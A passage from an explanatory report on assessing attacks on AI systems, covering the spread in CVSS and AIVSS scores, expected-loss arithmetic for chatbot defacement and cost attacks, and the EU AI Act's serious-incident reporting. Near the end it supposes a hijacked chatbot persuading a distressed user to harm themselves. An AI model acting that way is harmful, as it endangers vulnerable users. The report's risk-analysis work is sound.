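There seems to be no published study of how consistently different people score AI vulnerabilities. The closest evidence concerns ordinary software, where Rapid7 attributes some of the variation in CVSS scores to human bias and to how assessors interpret the inputs, but doesn't measure how much assessors agree.

The two cases suggest that careful raters could give the same attack quite different CVSS scores. Anyone can open a social media account, so one rater might decide that the defacement needs no privileges, which raises its score from 5.3 to 6.9. Scores for the bypass could vary more. The score is 7.1 if a rater thinks that an antivirus product that misses most disguised malware has completely lost its integrity, and 8.7 if she treats the whole computer as the vulnerable system and assumes that the malware takes it over. For the bypass, 5.3 is closer to how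 CVSS is meant to work, because the malware, not the flaw, does the later damage, but 8.7 is closer to what a customer cares about.

AIVSS adds ten more judgements. Each half-point on a factor moves the defacement's score by about 0.24, so a rater who marked four factors half a point lower would get 6.9, which is Medium instead of High. If two people score a case separately, as with ATLAS coding, they should compare their inputs before their totals, because they can disagree on the inputs and still reach the same total.

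### Expected loss

Expected loss is the number of attacks a company expects in a year multiplied by the average cost of one. It is the only one of these methods that puts the harm from a racist chatbot and an inflated bill on the same scale, and the company can compare the result directly with the price of a defence.

Suppose a company expects a defacement once in five years, at a cost of $2 million, and a cost attack four times a year, at $60,000 each:

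defacement: 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000 a year

cost attacks: 4 × $60,000 = $240,000 a year

Defacement looks like the bigger problem, but that ranking depends on the "once in five years" estimate, which is largely a guess, whereas the company can check the cost attacks against its own bills. If the true frequency could be five times lower or higher, the expected loss from defacement is anywhere from $80,000 to $2 million a year. The ranking reverses if defacements happen less than about once in eight years, and few companies could tell that rate from once in five.

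The middle guess isn't even the right average. If once in 25 years, once in five and once a year are equally likely, the expected loss is

($80,000 + $400,000 + $2,000,000) / 3 = $827,000

because the high figure is so much further from the middle than the low one.

Five years without a defacement greatly lowers the estimated loss from defacement. If defacements occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in that time is 82% at the lowest rate, 37% at the middle one and 0.7% at the highest. Weighting the three losses by those chances gives an average of about $189,000. Cost attacks are therefore the bigger concern for a company that has run the same chatbot for five years without a defacement, while defacement is the bigger concern for one that has just launched its chatbot. That conclusion depends on the three rates chosen at the start, and it fails if attackers have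 recently become more interested in chatbots.

The $2 million is uncertain too, since most of it may be reputational damage. An average also doesn't show the size of each loss. Four bills of $60,000 are a nuisance, but a single loss of $2 million could close a small company, so the company might sensibly insure against the defacement even if the expected loss from it is smaller.

Some published schemes provide estimates of the missing frequencies. *CORTEX* (2025) sorts failures of AI systems into 29 groups and scores them partly by likelihood times impact, after an analysis of more than 1,200 cases in the AI Incident Database. Using incident data is better than guessing, but public databases omit many attacks.

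A company's expected loss also leaves out people like the unpaid plumber unless somebody adds their losses deliberately.

### What the law requires companies to report

The law sets a threshold of its own. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
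- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't require an attacker. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider, normally the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

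Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define and regulate those. The reason given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* has the amended dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
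| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, the duty in Article 73 applies to few systems, if any. Even afterwards, it may not cover every system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them later.

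Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as a systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The scope of this duty is unsettled. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

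Purely reputational damage would almost certainly not count, because embarrassment, lost customers and a lower share price aren't among the four results. A company could try to argue that lost revenue is harm to property, but that would be a very broad reading of the term. A defacement could still qualify if it harmed people, for example if a hijacked chatbot persuaded a distressed user to harm themselves. Even then, reporting would be mandatory only if the chatbot were a high-risk system or the developer of its model had the separate duty to report.

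By this test, neither the attack on Tay nor the Cylance bypass would have been reportable, since an entertainment chatbot and an antivirus product wouldn't normally be high-risk systems. An attack on software that decides benefit claims could be reportable if it led the software to refuse people because of their ethnicity, even if the owner lost no money.

Other laws may apply when the AI Act doesn't. Data breach laws in Maine and Nebraska required Meta to notify those states about the stolen Instagram accounts. These laws apply based on whose information was exposed, whether or not an AI system was involved.
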